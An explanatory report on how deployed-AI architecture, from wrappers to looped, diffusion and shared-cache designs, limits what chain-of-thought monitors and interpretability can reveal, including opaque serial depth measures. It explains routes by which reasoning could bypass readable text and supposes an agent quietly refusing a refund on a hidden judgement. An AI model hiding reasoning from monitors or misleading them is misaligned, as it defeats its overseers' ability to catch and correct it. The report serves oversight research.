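# How system design affects what interpretability can reveal about a deployed AI system

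## What is there to inspect in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is a trained neural network in use, together with the instructions and software around it. An airline's customer-service chatbot, for example, includes a language model, the airline's instructions to it, a search function for policy documents, a link to the booking database and usually some filters. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a system like this arrives at what it writes and does. How much they can learn depends a good deal on engineering choices that other people made for other reasons, such as speed or cost.

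The *model* is the neural network alone, which consists of its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the computation they define. The *system* is the model plus everything used with it, including instructions, retrieval, tools, memory, filters, serving software and the interface. A *wrapper* is any layer between the user and the model that changes the model's input or output.

Developers often test the model apart from the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's scores on difficult safety prompts "without system-level safeguards". Its jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get the model to give harmful help, also target the model directly, although the product adds classifiers that make such attacks much harder. A prompt that succeeds in the test could therefore fail in the product. Auditors can make the same distinction. *How frontier AI companies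 could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists dangerous capabilities among model-level risks, and access controls, logging and incident response among system-level ones.

*Interpretability* is the study of how a model produces its outputs, from its internal states or its written reasoning. *Explainability* is the ability to tell a person correctly why a particular outcome occurred. A researcher who finds the internal pattern that made the model write "not eligible" has done interpretability. The passenger who asks why the refund was refused wants an explanation, and the correct one may be that the airline forgot to update a web page. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, and the wider field's vocabulary is also unsettled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment and still described the common terminology as "nascent".

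### How a model produces text

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, write the computation in a form that, for an ordinary transformer, comes down to

F = lmhead ∘ Mᴸ ∘ emb

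which reads from right to left. The embedding (emb) turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of L layers (Mᴸ). In each layer an "attention" step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network processes each position separately, and the layer adds the results to the vector it received. Finally the output head (lmhead) converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

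The vectors a model computes along the way are its *activations*. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each vector produces 144 million numbers for a 300-token reply, counting only the output of each layer.

The scores still have to become a word. The software turns them into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature, and then it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Say that at some point in the airline's reply only two tokens are in play, "cannot" with a score of 2 and "can" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the software picks "cannot" 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The activations are identical in both cases, so a perfect reading of them would still leave the outcome partly to a draw that happens outside the network. Operators often trim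 the list of candidates as well. Wang and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0.6 with a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the likeliest tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the stack again for the next one, reusing stored activations from earlier positions to save computation. This loop produces everything the model writes, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to write a chain of thought by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. *Latent reasoning* is reasoning that takes several steps within the activations without being written as text.

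### The refused refund

Suppose a passenger cancels a trip after a death in the family and asks the airline's agent for a refund. The agent replies that the ticket does not qualify. The table traces the request through the system and lists what each part leaves to inspect afterwards.

| Part | What it does in this case | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the airline's standing instructions, such as "apply the fare rules and promise no exceptions" | Text |
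| Router | Sends the request to a small, cheap model or to a larger one | A log entry if the operator keeps one, otherwise nothing |
| Model | Computes each token | Activations, which disappear unless the software saves them |
| Chain of thought | Works through the request before acting | Text |
| Document retrieval | Finds passages of the refund policy that seem to match | Text of the passages, and perhaps a log entry for the search |
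| Booking tool | Looks up the fare class and dates | A log entry with the query and the result |
| Stored notes | Supply remarks from earlier chats, such as "has asked for refunds before" | Text, in present systems |
| Output filter | Blocks or rewrites a draft that breaks a rule | A log entry if the operator keeps one, otherwise nothing |
| Reply | Tells the passenger the result | Text |

A real run is messier than this. The model may write some reasoning, search the documents, write more reasoning using the passages it found, query the booking tool, and then repeat some of these steps. Each result is added as tokens to the text the model reads, which also contains the system prompt and the passenger's message. The router and the filter act before and after the model, so what they do may not appear anywhere in that text. The passenger receives only what is in the last row.

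In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later said the airline did not allow this. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the tribunal awarded damages of $650.88 plus interest and fees. It held that relying on the chatbot was reasonable because a customer has no way to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't. That reasoning requires only the text of the chat and the airline's policy, not information from inside the model.

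### Ways of reading the signals

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept from activations. For the airline, the researcher might collect activations from a few thousand chats, label each chat by whether the passenger mentioned a bereavement, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The sum then gives a score for any new chat. Probes take little compute to run, and Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that developers are starting to use them in some products. A high score shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model used it.

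A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* are meant to avoid this. Single numbers in an activation vector tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. The training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of too many features. People (or other models) then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, perhaps "refund request" or "grief". The names are guesses, and the rebuilt vector never fully matches the original. According to Taylor's summary, the more advanced methods for reading a model's internals are experimental, and auditors try them but they are not mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

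The *logit lens* applies the output head, normally used only on the last layer, to the activations of a middle layer. The result is a list of the tokens the model would favour if the computation stopped there. In the refund case, "unfortunately" might reach the top of the list two thirds of the way through the layers, before the model has written anything. Early layers may encode information in a form the output head can't decode, in which case the list is uninformative.

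*Feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and it doesn't need access to the inside of the model. LIME does this by making many small changes to one input, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory that sets each input's share to its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. In a made-up example, the chance of a refusal is 10% with neither the fare class nor the policy page, 30% with the fare class alone, 50% with the policy page alone, and 90% with both. The fare class adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The policy page adds 40 or 60, so its share is 50. The shares sum to the full 80-point rise. With many inputs there are too many combinations to compute, so the software has to estimate the shares. The shares also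 depend on what replaces the policy page when it is removed, such as a blank or some other page.

A *chain of thought* is attractive to inspect because anyone can read it, but it is an incomplete record of the process behind a model's output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it to the activations at a single layer, which don't represent the entire process behind a prediction either, and argues that an incomplete record can still be a valuable layer of safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets a condition for this use. Whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, that reasoning must appear in the text in a form the monitor can read.

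A *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and state changes in one run. Reading the trace of the refused refund might quickly show that the search returned last year's policy. An investigator can also *replay* the case with the current policy and see whether the refusal goes away. One replay proves little because the model's output is sampled randomly, so it is better to run the case many times with each policy and compare how often the system refuses. Both methods require the operator to have saved the trace.

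### Monitors and monitorability

A *monitor* inspects signals from a system and predicts some property of its behaviour. It may be a person but is usually a second model, because people can't read every chat. *Monitorability* is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property from particular signals. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. Both meanings differ from *faithfulness*, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the reasoning that took place. A chain of thought could omit much of what happened in the network and still contain the information a monitor needs.

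What the monitor receives is its *scope*. OpenAI defines three in the Astra card, in a passage that the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* reproduces:

- A reasoning-only monitor (OpenAI writes "CoT-only") receives the inputs and the chain of thought.
- An action-only monitor receives the inputs, the outputs, the tool calls and what the tools returned.
- A full-context monitor receives all of these, and is the kind OpenAI runs on Astra in production.

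If the booking tool returned "refundable" and the agent refused the refund anyway, an action-only monitor can catch the mismatch because it sees both facts. But if the fare rules allow discretion and the agent remarks in its chain of thought that this passenger seems unlikely to complain, the refusal looks like any other, and only a monitor that can read the reasoning might catch the problem. A wrongly refused refund usually isn't obviously incriminating, and Taylor makes the general point that action-only monitoring gives a baseline where harmful actions are.

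Researchers measure monitorability in several ways. OpenAI reports recall, the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. Wang and colleagues include the right answer in the prompt as the user's guess, and the monitor must tell whether the chain of thought states that the model relied on it. The score allows for runs that would have succeeded without the hint. If the hint raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes are due to it, so a good monitor should flag at least half of them. A monitor that flags a quarter of them scores 0.5.

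Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask what the chain of thought adds over the prompt alone. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property of interest, for instance whether the refusal breaks the airline's own policy. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads X and Z, minus the accuracy of the best possible one that reads only X. They prove that

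0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X))

where I(Y;Z|X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reveals about Y to someone who already knows X. If that quantity is 0.02 (in natural units), even a perfect monitor gains at most 20 percentage points from reading the reasoning.

The same analysis shows why a chain of thought can affect the answer and still be useless to a monitor. It must carry some information about the output to provide any uplift, but that information may not help the monitor judge the output. For example, the agent's reasoning could determine the full wording of the refusal without revealing whether the refusal was proper. Anwar and colleagues give two reasons why real monitors also fall short of the ideal. A monitor may misread how the reasoning leads to the output, or it may judge the output badly even when it knows what the output will be. They expect bad judgement to be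 the bigger problem with current models, and cite cases where plausible excuses misled monitors.

A monitorability score therefore applies only to a specific combination of model, property, monitor and scope. Changing the monitor changes the score, even if the model stays the same.

### What present oversight rests on

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, the broadest survey so far of whether these signals will last. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from frontier AI developers, government, NGOs and academia, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They covered five sources of signal: the model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training for honesty. For each, they examined which properties of current systems oversight relies on, how those properties could weaken, and how developers could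 preserve them.

Their main finding is that oversight depends on contingent properties, which hold because of how people happen to build AI systems today. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the same work, gives the examples of text-based reasoning, internal representations that humans can interpret, and models' limited ability to game evaluations. The airline's investigator can read the agent's notes because current systems store memories as text. A later design could store them as vectors, perhaps to save space, with no noticeable difference at the refunds desk.

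The team identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, and rated the likelihood and severity of each over the period before AI research and development is fully automated. These ratings are judgements, and the team treats any single pathway as uncertain, so its case rests on the number of pathways. AISI thinks existing techniques largely work on today's systems, and Taylor, speaking personally, calls current oversight "pretty decent". But measurements have since begun to support the forecast. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the relevant properties while testing frontier models before release, and found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

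The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. AISI warns that if this happens, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear.

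## How does architecture limit the reasoning a model can do without writing it down?

Suppose the refund request depends on a chain of rules. The fare class decides which rule applies, the rule has an exception for bereavement, the exception has a deadline, and the deadline depends on whether the passenger has already flown. Each step depends on the answer to the one before. A transformer can do some steps like these in its activations while it computes a single token, but its architecture limits how many.

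Architecture limits unwritten reasoning because information inside the model can move only up through the layers and forward along the text. At each position in the text, a layer receives what the layer below computed for that position and earlier ones. Once a result reaches the top layer, no layer is left to build on it. The software turns the result into a token, which enters at the bottom layer when the model computes the next token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues from this that any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory.

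A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit. A 60-layer model that reads 10,000 tokens does an enormous amount of computation, but most of it happens in parallel, and no chain of dependent steps within it spans more than 60 layers. The *KV cache*, named after the "keys" and "values" that attention reads, doesn't raise the limit either. It stores what each layer computed at earlier positions so that the software can reuse it for speed, and a later token reads it at the same layer.

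A model therefore has to write something down to finish a task that needs enough serial steps. On easier tasks it may write out its reasoning only out of habit, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that future models may lose that habit. Even on hard tasks, the text may not reveal all of the model's reasoning to readers. A model could use words in a sense that readers don't know, although training on human text makes this unlikely by default. The text might also contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Some harmful decisions take little reasoning at all. If the airline's agent refuses a refund because the passenger seems unlikely to complain, that inference probably fits in a single pass.

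### Opaque serial depth

Layers are an awkward unit for this limit because it isn't obvious whether a normalisation step counts as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple multiplication by weights. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

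A *circuit* breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, connected by wires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. They also allow gates that apply a function to one number, if the function is made of smooth (strictly, analytic) pieces. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Depth is also the time the computation would take if every gate had its own processor, so it counts only the steps that must happen one after another.

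Many circuits can compute the same function f, and the definition takes the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over C of ( max over P of length(P) )

Here C ranges over the circuits that compute f and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, and P ranges over the paths in C. Without the size limit, a fairly shallow circuit could compute any function by using a huge table that lists the answer to every possible input.

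The analyst then marks some nodes of the circuit as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. A whole reply is one large circuit with a copy of the network for each token, and the tokens connect the copies. For an interpretable node u, let fᵘ be the function that computes u from the interpretable nodes before it. The *opaque serial depth* is the largest value of Depth(fᵘ) over all interpretable nodes u, which is the longest run of dependent steps between one interpretable node and the next.

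Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound on its depth. They run a depth-first search backward from each interpretable node through the operations that feed it, stopping at any other interpretable node. The total at each operation is its own depth plus the largest total among its inputs. An operation on many numbers counts as a tree of two-number gates, so adding eight numbers takes three steps (eight numbers become four, then two, then one), and adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps.

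Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (1). The four neurons work at the same time, so the layer has a depth of 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies a ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
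- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If both hidden layers had 1,024 neurons, each sum would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the total would be 2 + 12 + 11 = 25. The network would be 256 times as wide but less than three times as deep.

The same procedure works on real models such as Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google with 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole text of T tokens, and each has a depth of 151 + 2·log₂ T. The input and output stages add 48, so the total depth is 4,370 + 8·log₂ T, or 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens.

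| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The 27B model has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the 1B model's depth of 4,490. Within one family of ordinary transformers, this measure of depth mostly follows the number of layers. It is more useful for comparing different architectures.

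### Recurrence, latent reasoning and memory

L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of an activation vector. A depth of O(x) grows no faster than x, up to a constant factor.

In a transformer, each layer sums lists of D numbers, which takes a depth of about log D, and attention sums over T tokens, which takes a depth of about log T. A path passes through L layers before reaching a readable token, so its depth is O(L(log T + log D)).

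A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes a state vector to the next position. An opaque path can go up through at most L layers and forward through at most T positions. Each move adds about log D to the depth, so the total is O((L + T) log D). Every token adds a step to the path, whereas attention can reach any earlier position in one step.

In *continuous latent chain of thought*, the model feeds its final activation vector back in as the next input, without choosing a token. Meta's COCONUT (2024) is the usual example. Because the last layer's output returns to the first layer, a computation can pass through all the layers once for each step of thought. With K steps, the depth is O(L·K(log T + log D)).

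A *persistent opaque memory* stores activations from one query to the next. The model can read an entry, compute with it, write back the result and continue from there a week later. A formula in L, T and D alone therefore can't limit the depth of the computation stored in the memory. Any limit would also have to depend on how many times the model has run or written to the memory.

The next table shows what these formulas give, without their constants, for a made-up example with 50 layers, 10,000 tokens, vectors of length 4,096 and, for latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps.

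| Design | Calculation | Rough depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | 50 × (14 + 12) | 1,300 |
| Recurrent network | (50 + 10,000) × 12 | 120,600 |
| Continuous latent chain of thought | 1,000 × 50 × (14 + 12) | 1,300,000 |
| Persistent opaque memory | none | no limit |

The figure for recurrent networks is too high for some of them. Mamba, a recurrent design, normally processes one token at a time, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can process them in parallel. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, points out that Mamba's true depth is therefore only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. The figure for latent chain of thought assumes that nobody can read the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether that is true, because a tool such as the logit lens might turn the vectors into tokens.

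Passing vectors from one step to the next removes the limit on unwritten reasoning even when the model also writes text. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes the "full-bandwidth transformer" of August 2026, in which the model picks a token as usual but also passes its final hidden state to the next step, using a learned gate to mix the two. The user would see an ordinary chain of thought, but the hidden states could also carry opaque reasoning from step to step throughout the reply.

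### Looped transformers

A *looped transformer* passes its hidden state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic form as

h₀ = P(x),  hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ) for r = 0, …, R − 1,  ŷ = G(h_R)

P and G are optional layers that run once, at the start and the end. F is the shared block, which runs R times with the same weights. The effective depth in layers is

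fixed layers + (number of loops × layers in the loop)

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. It has the weights of only 8 layers, but running the loop 32 times gives it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Other looped models repeat the entire stack. By Raschka's count, Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192.

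Developers loop layers to get more computation from the same number of weights, and some of that computation seems to help with reasoning. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn without the loop, on the same 180 billion tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this version solved 1.8% and the looped model 9.0% under strict marking. The looped model did far more computation per token, though, so the gap could come from the extra compute rather than from looping itself. In 2025, Le and colleagues reported a cleaner comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and an ordinary 24-layer model. Both executed 24 layers and trained on the same amount of text. The looped model scored higher on maths word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text in general, so two models of equal depth can evidently differ in how much reasoning they do.

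The fact that a model loops its layers is weak evidence of how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as one with 120 ordinary layers. The number of loops matters, and Huginn's operator chooses it. At 64 loops, the same weights have an effective depth of 260 layers.

### Redwood's test for readable text

All of these depths depend on which nodes the analyst marks as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to judgement. In September 2026 Redwood Research proposed a fixed rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call the resulting measure NLS depth, where the letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated. Nodes in the computation count as readable if they meet these conditions:

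- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code and images qualify as well as prose.
- Developers have not added outputs whose meaning comes from somewhere else.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as another kind of data.
- Training does not send gradients back through the outputs, adjusting them as if they were ordinary activations. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this, but state it separately because it matters so much.

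COCONUT fails the rule because its thoughts are arbitrary vectors. A method that teaches a model to reason in newly invented tokens also fails, even though the tokens are discrete. Nor could a developer satisfy the rule by training one network to encode activations as English text and another to decode them, then claiming that the model reasons in English. The sentences might look sensible, but training would have shaped them to encode activations, so their apparent meaning could be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

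Text that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still passes because Sheffield and colleagues want a measure that a company can calculate before it trains a model, from the architecture and the plans for training and deployment. Nobody knows at that stage how legible the text will be.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, their approximate formula is

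NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has vectors of length 1,152, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood Research's detailed count for the same model is 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. The counts differ partly because Redwood uses different rules for gates. It allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, with at most 10²⁶ gates in the circuit. A single gate can then do several small operations at once, or take in four 16-bit numbers instead of two. Redwood also moves much of the normalisation work off the longest path. Depths are comparable only when they are calculated under the same rules. Redwood suggests that developers of secret models report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

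By this measure, ordinary transformers have deepened slowly. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Redwood finds that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the parameters a model uses per token. If developers keep scaling parameters and data together, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth should grow by about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22). Switching to 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would immediately multiply depth by 1,000, an increase that would take more than 30 years at that rate. The measure is not very reliable for small differences, but it is useful for differences this large.

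Two Chinese open models show how shaky those can be. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both have much more depth per layer than other transformers. In Kimi-K3 the cause is "delta attention", which carries a running state from token to token. Redwood considers this somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro the cause is a repeated normalisation step. It runs twice in each of 61 layers and adds 100 each time, for 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. Each run takes in just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning, and Redwood calls the high figure a flaw in its definition. (Leaving these steps out shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because other long paths run alongside them.)

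Both verdicts seem reasonable, but Redwood reached them by considering the purpose of the extra depth, which the number doesn't measure. A developer whose model scored badly could ask for a similar exception, and an outsider would need architectural details to judge the request.

### What the bounds can and can't show

An upper bound can show that a model is shallow, but not that it is deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that computes bounds in seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand, because it misses shortcuts that a person would spot. It gives 5,728 for the 1B model. An overestimate of 28% hardly matters when the difference is a factor of 1,000, but it could easily reverse a comparison between two similar models.

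The evidence on *mixture-of-experts* models has this problem. In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture with 11 billion active parameters and got 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixtures are likely shallower than ordinary, dense models. But their mixture had 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48. It also had narrower vectors, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens, whereas Gemma's figure is for about 128,000. The difference in layers alone would produce a ratio of 1.7, compared with the observed 2.75.

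Later figures show the opposite. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, applied the same program to Gemma 4 and got 21,235 for the 26B mixture and 13,750 for the 31B dense model. But the mixture's figure includes sorting that adds nothing to the reasoning. To process tokens efficiently, the code sorts them by expert and then puts them back in order, and the program counts this as serial depth. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the experts. In theory they should have little effect, because an expert layer and an ordinary one both contribute about log D. A mixture might still be shallower in practice if its developer adds experts instead of layers.

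What counts as readable can affect the calculated depth far more than anything above. Some methods feed the model a probability-weighted blend of several likely tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard these blends as interpretable because they consist of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed, while Sheffield and colleagues don't because the model wasn't given blends in pretraining. Over a 1,000-step chain of thought, the depths calculated under these two views differ by a factor of 1,000. Engels and colleagues calculate that DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, has either 28.6 or 1.1 times the depth of the matching Gemma 4 model, depending on whether its intermediate states count as readable.

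Experiments can help settle such cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked nodes. They also suggest paraphrasing the text and checking whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the model may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. Performance can also drop because the paraphrase is unfamiliar, so this check needs some retraining as a control. But both experiments require a finished model, and a depth measure is useful mainly because it can be applied before the model is finished.

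Even a readable node shows only what the model had produced at one point in its computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose text changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" between two steps. Both sentences are readable, but neither shows why the model changed its answer.

Training can also change how much a model writes, and how informative the text is, without changing the model's depth. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that an added training objective made chains of thought more useful to monitors. Training can also reduce what a model writes, by teaching it to fit several steps of written reasoning into one pass. Redwood correctly counts such a model as no deeper than before, because it has only learned to use more of its existing depth. Two airlines could therefore run agents with identical architectures, and one agent might explain every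 refusal in its chain of thought while the other wrote almost nothing.

### When loops share a cache

The limit for looped models rests on a detail of how the software stores activations. In a standard looped transformer, every loop writes its own keys and values. At a given layer, loop r at position i reads the set

C⁽ʳ⁾(i) = { (kⱼ⁽ʳ⁾, vⱼ⁽ʳ⁾) : j ≤ i }

which *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) gives in nearly this form. The fifth loop, for example, sees only what the fifth loop computed for earlier tokens. Information still moves up and forward, as in an ordinary transformer, and the effective depth still limits what happens between one written token and the next.

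Keeping a separate cache for each loop takes a lot of memory. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) gives the example of a model that runs 24 layers four times, which has the weights of a 24-layer model and the cache of a 96-layer one. The operator needs a cache this large for every conversation in progress, and so has a strong incentive to let the loops share cache entries. In *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), sharing cut cache memory by a factor of 5.2 at eight loops.

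Some ways of sharing the cache between loops let early loops on one token read results from later loops on the previous token. Geiping and colleagues describe one in which the cache has a fixed number of slots, say 16, and loop 17 overwrites the slot that loop 1 used. Suppose that Huginn runs 32 loops per token. When it finishes a token, the slot for loop 1 contains the result from loop 17, which the model reads during loop 1 of the next token. It then runs 16 more loops before overwriting that slot, and the following token starts from the new result. With four layers per loop, the chain of computation grows by 64 layers per token. Over a 300-token reply it could reach about 19,000 layers, compared with 132 for one token.

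The model would still have to produce 300 tokens, but they could be filler. The argument that long reasoning must pass through the text would no longer hold, even with a small fixed number of loops per token. The route exists only while the model is writing, because if the software processes a prompt all at once, every position goes through loop 1 together, before any results from loop 17 exist.

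Geiping and colleagues also tried a more direct method, in which each token's loops start from the previous token's final state. This saved one or two loops per token on average, and it also carries information from one token to the next without putting it in the text.

The general definition of opaque serial depth covers these cases if the analyst includes the cache in the circuit, but the shortcut of multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops misses them. Readers therefore need to know whether a published depth refers to one token or a whole reply. In a statement that Raschka reproduces, OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of GPT-6 Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not specify which kind of depth this was.

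A model may not use a route that its architecture opens. Geiping and colleagues added cache sharing to a model that had trained without it, and its score on a conversation benchmark didn't fall. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that when operators merge caches, the models have usually trained with separate ones, so training has given them no reason to route reasoning through a shared cache. Sharing also doesn't increase the minimum depth if it leaves a model's outputs essentially unchanged, because the version with separate caches is then a shallow circuit for the same function. Equal benchmark scores aren't enough to show that the outputs are essentially unchanged, since two models can score the same and still compute different functions.

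Sharing caches can make a model perform worse, as Nanbeige's developers found when they tried it. They released the version with separate caches. The objection is strongest for a model that trains with shared caches from the start, since reinforcement learning could then reward it for reasoning through them. But an operator could also make this reasoning possible without changing the model's weights, by turning on sharing to save memory, as Geiping and colleagues did.

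## Are diffusion and looped models harder to read in practice?

A design's opaque serial depth sets an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, but the model may leave out much less. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind audited DiffusionGemma, which writes text in blocks, and found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model it came from. In October that year, Wang and colleagues ran ByteDance's looped Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. Going from four loops to eight made the written reasoning less informative on three of eight tasks, mostly when the prompt asked the model to leave something out.

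### How DiffusionGemma writes

Google built DiffusionGemma for speed. An ordinary model fetches its weights from memory for every token, and when it serves one user at a time, the chip spends far longer fetching than calculating. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the diffusion model produces about 20 tokens each time the network runs, or roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip. Google made it by further training Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, on less than a tenth as many tokens as the original had seen.

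The airline's agent would write a reply with DiffusionGemma like this:

1. The network reads the prompt once, and the software stores the resulting keys and values.
2. The software fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens.
3. The network reads the whole canvas and scores every possible token at every position. Attention runs in both directions, so a position near the start can use the current guess for a position near the end.
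4. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a candidate token for each position. It keeps the candidates with the least uncertainty and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to 48 times. They usually stop after about 12, when the network is very confident and its best guess has stopped changing.

The model then adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one. It can revise any token on the current canvas but can't go back to an earlier canvas.

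The rule in step 4 uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. The software ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts each one if the entropies before it add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9. The software accepts the first four, because the three before the fourth add up to 0.09, and it randomises the fifth.

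Randomising a position removes the network's guess from the canvas. The guess survives in a *self-conditioning vector*, which the software computes for every position and passes to the next step:

Sᵗ = softmax(ℓᵗ/τₜ) · W_E

Here ℓᵗ is the table of scores at step t, τₜ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the steps, and W_E is the table of token embeddings. Each position's vector is therefore an average of embeddings, weighted by probability. If the network gives "cannot" 60% and "can" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cannot" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "can". A small network processes this mixture, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token now on the canvas.

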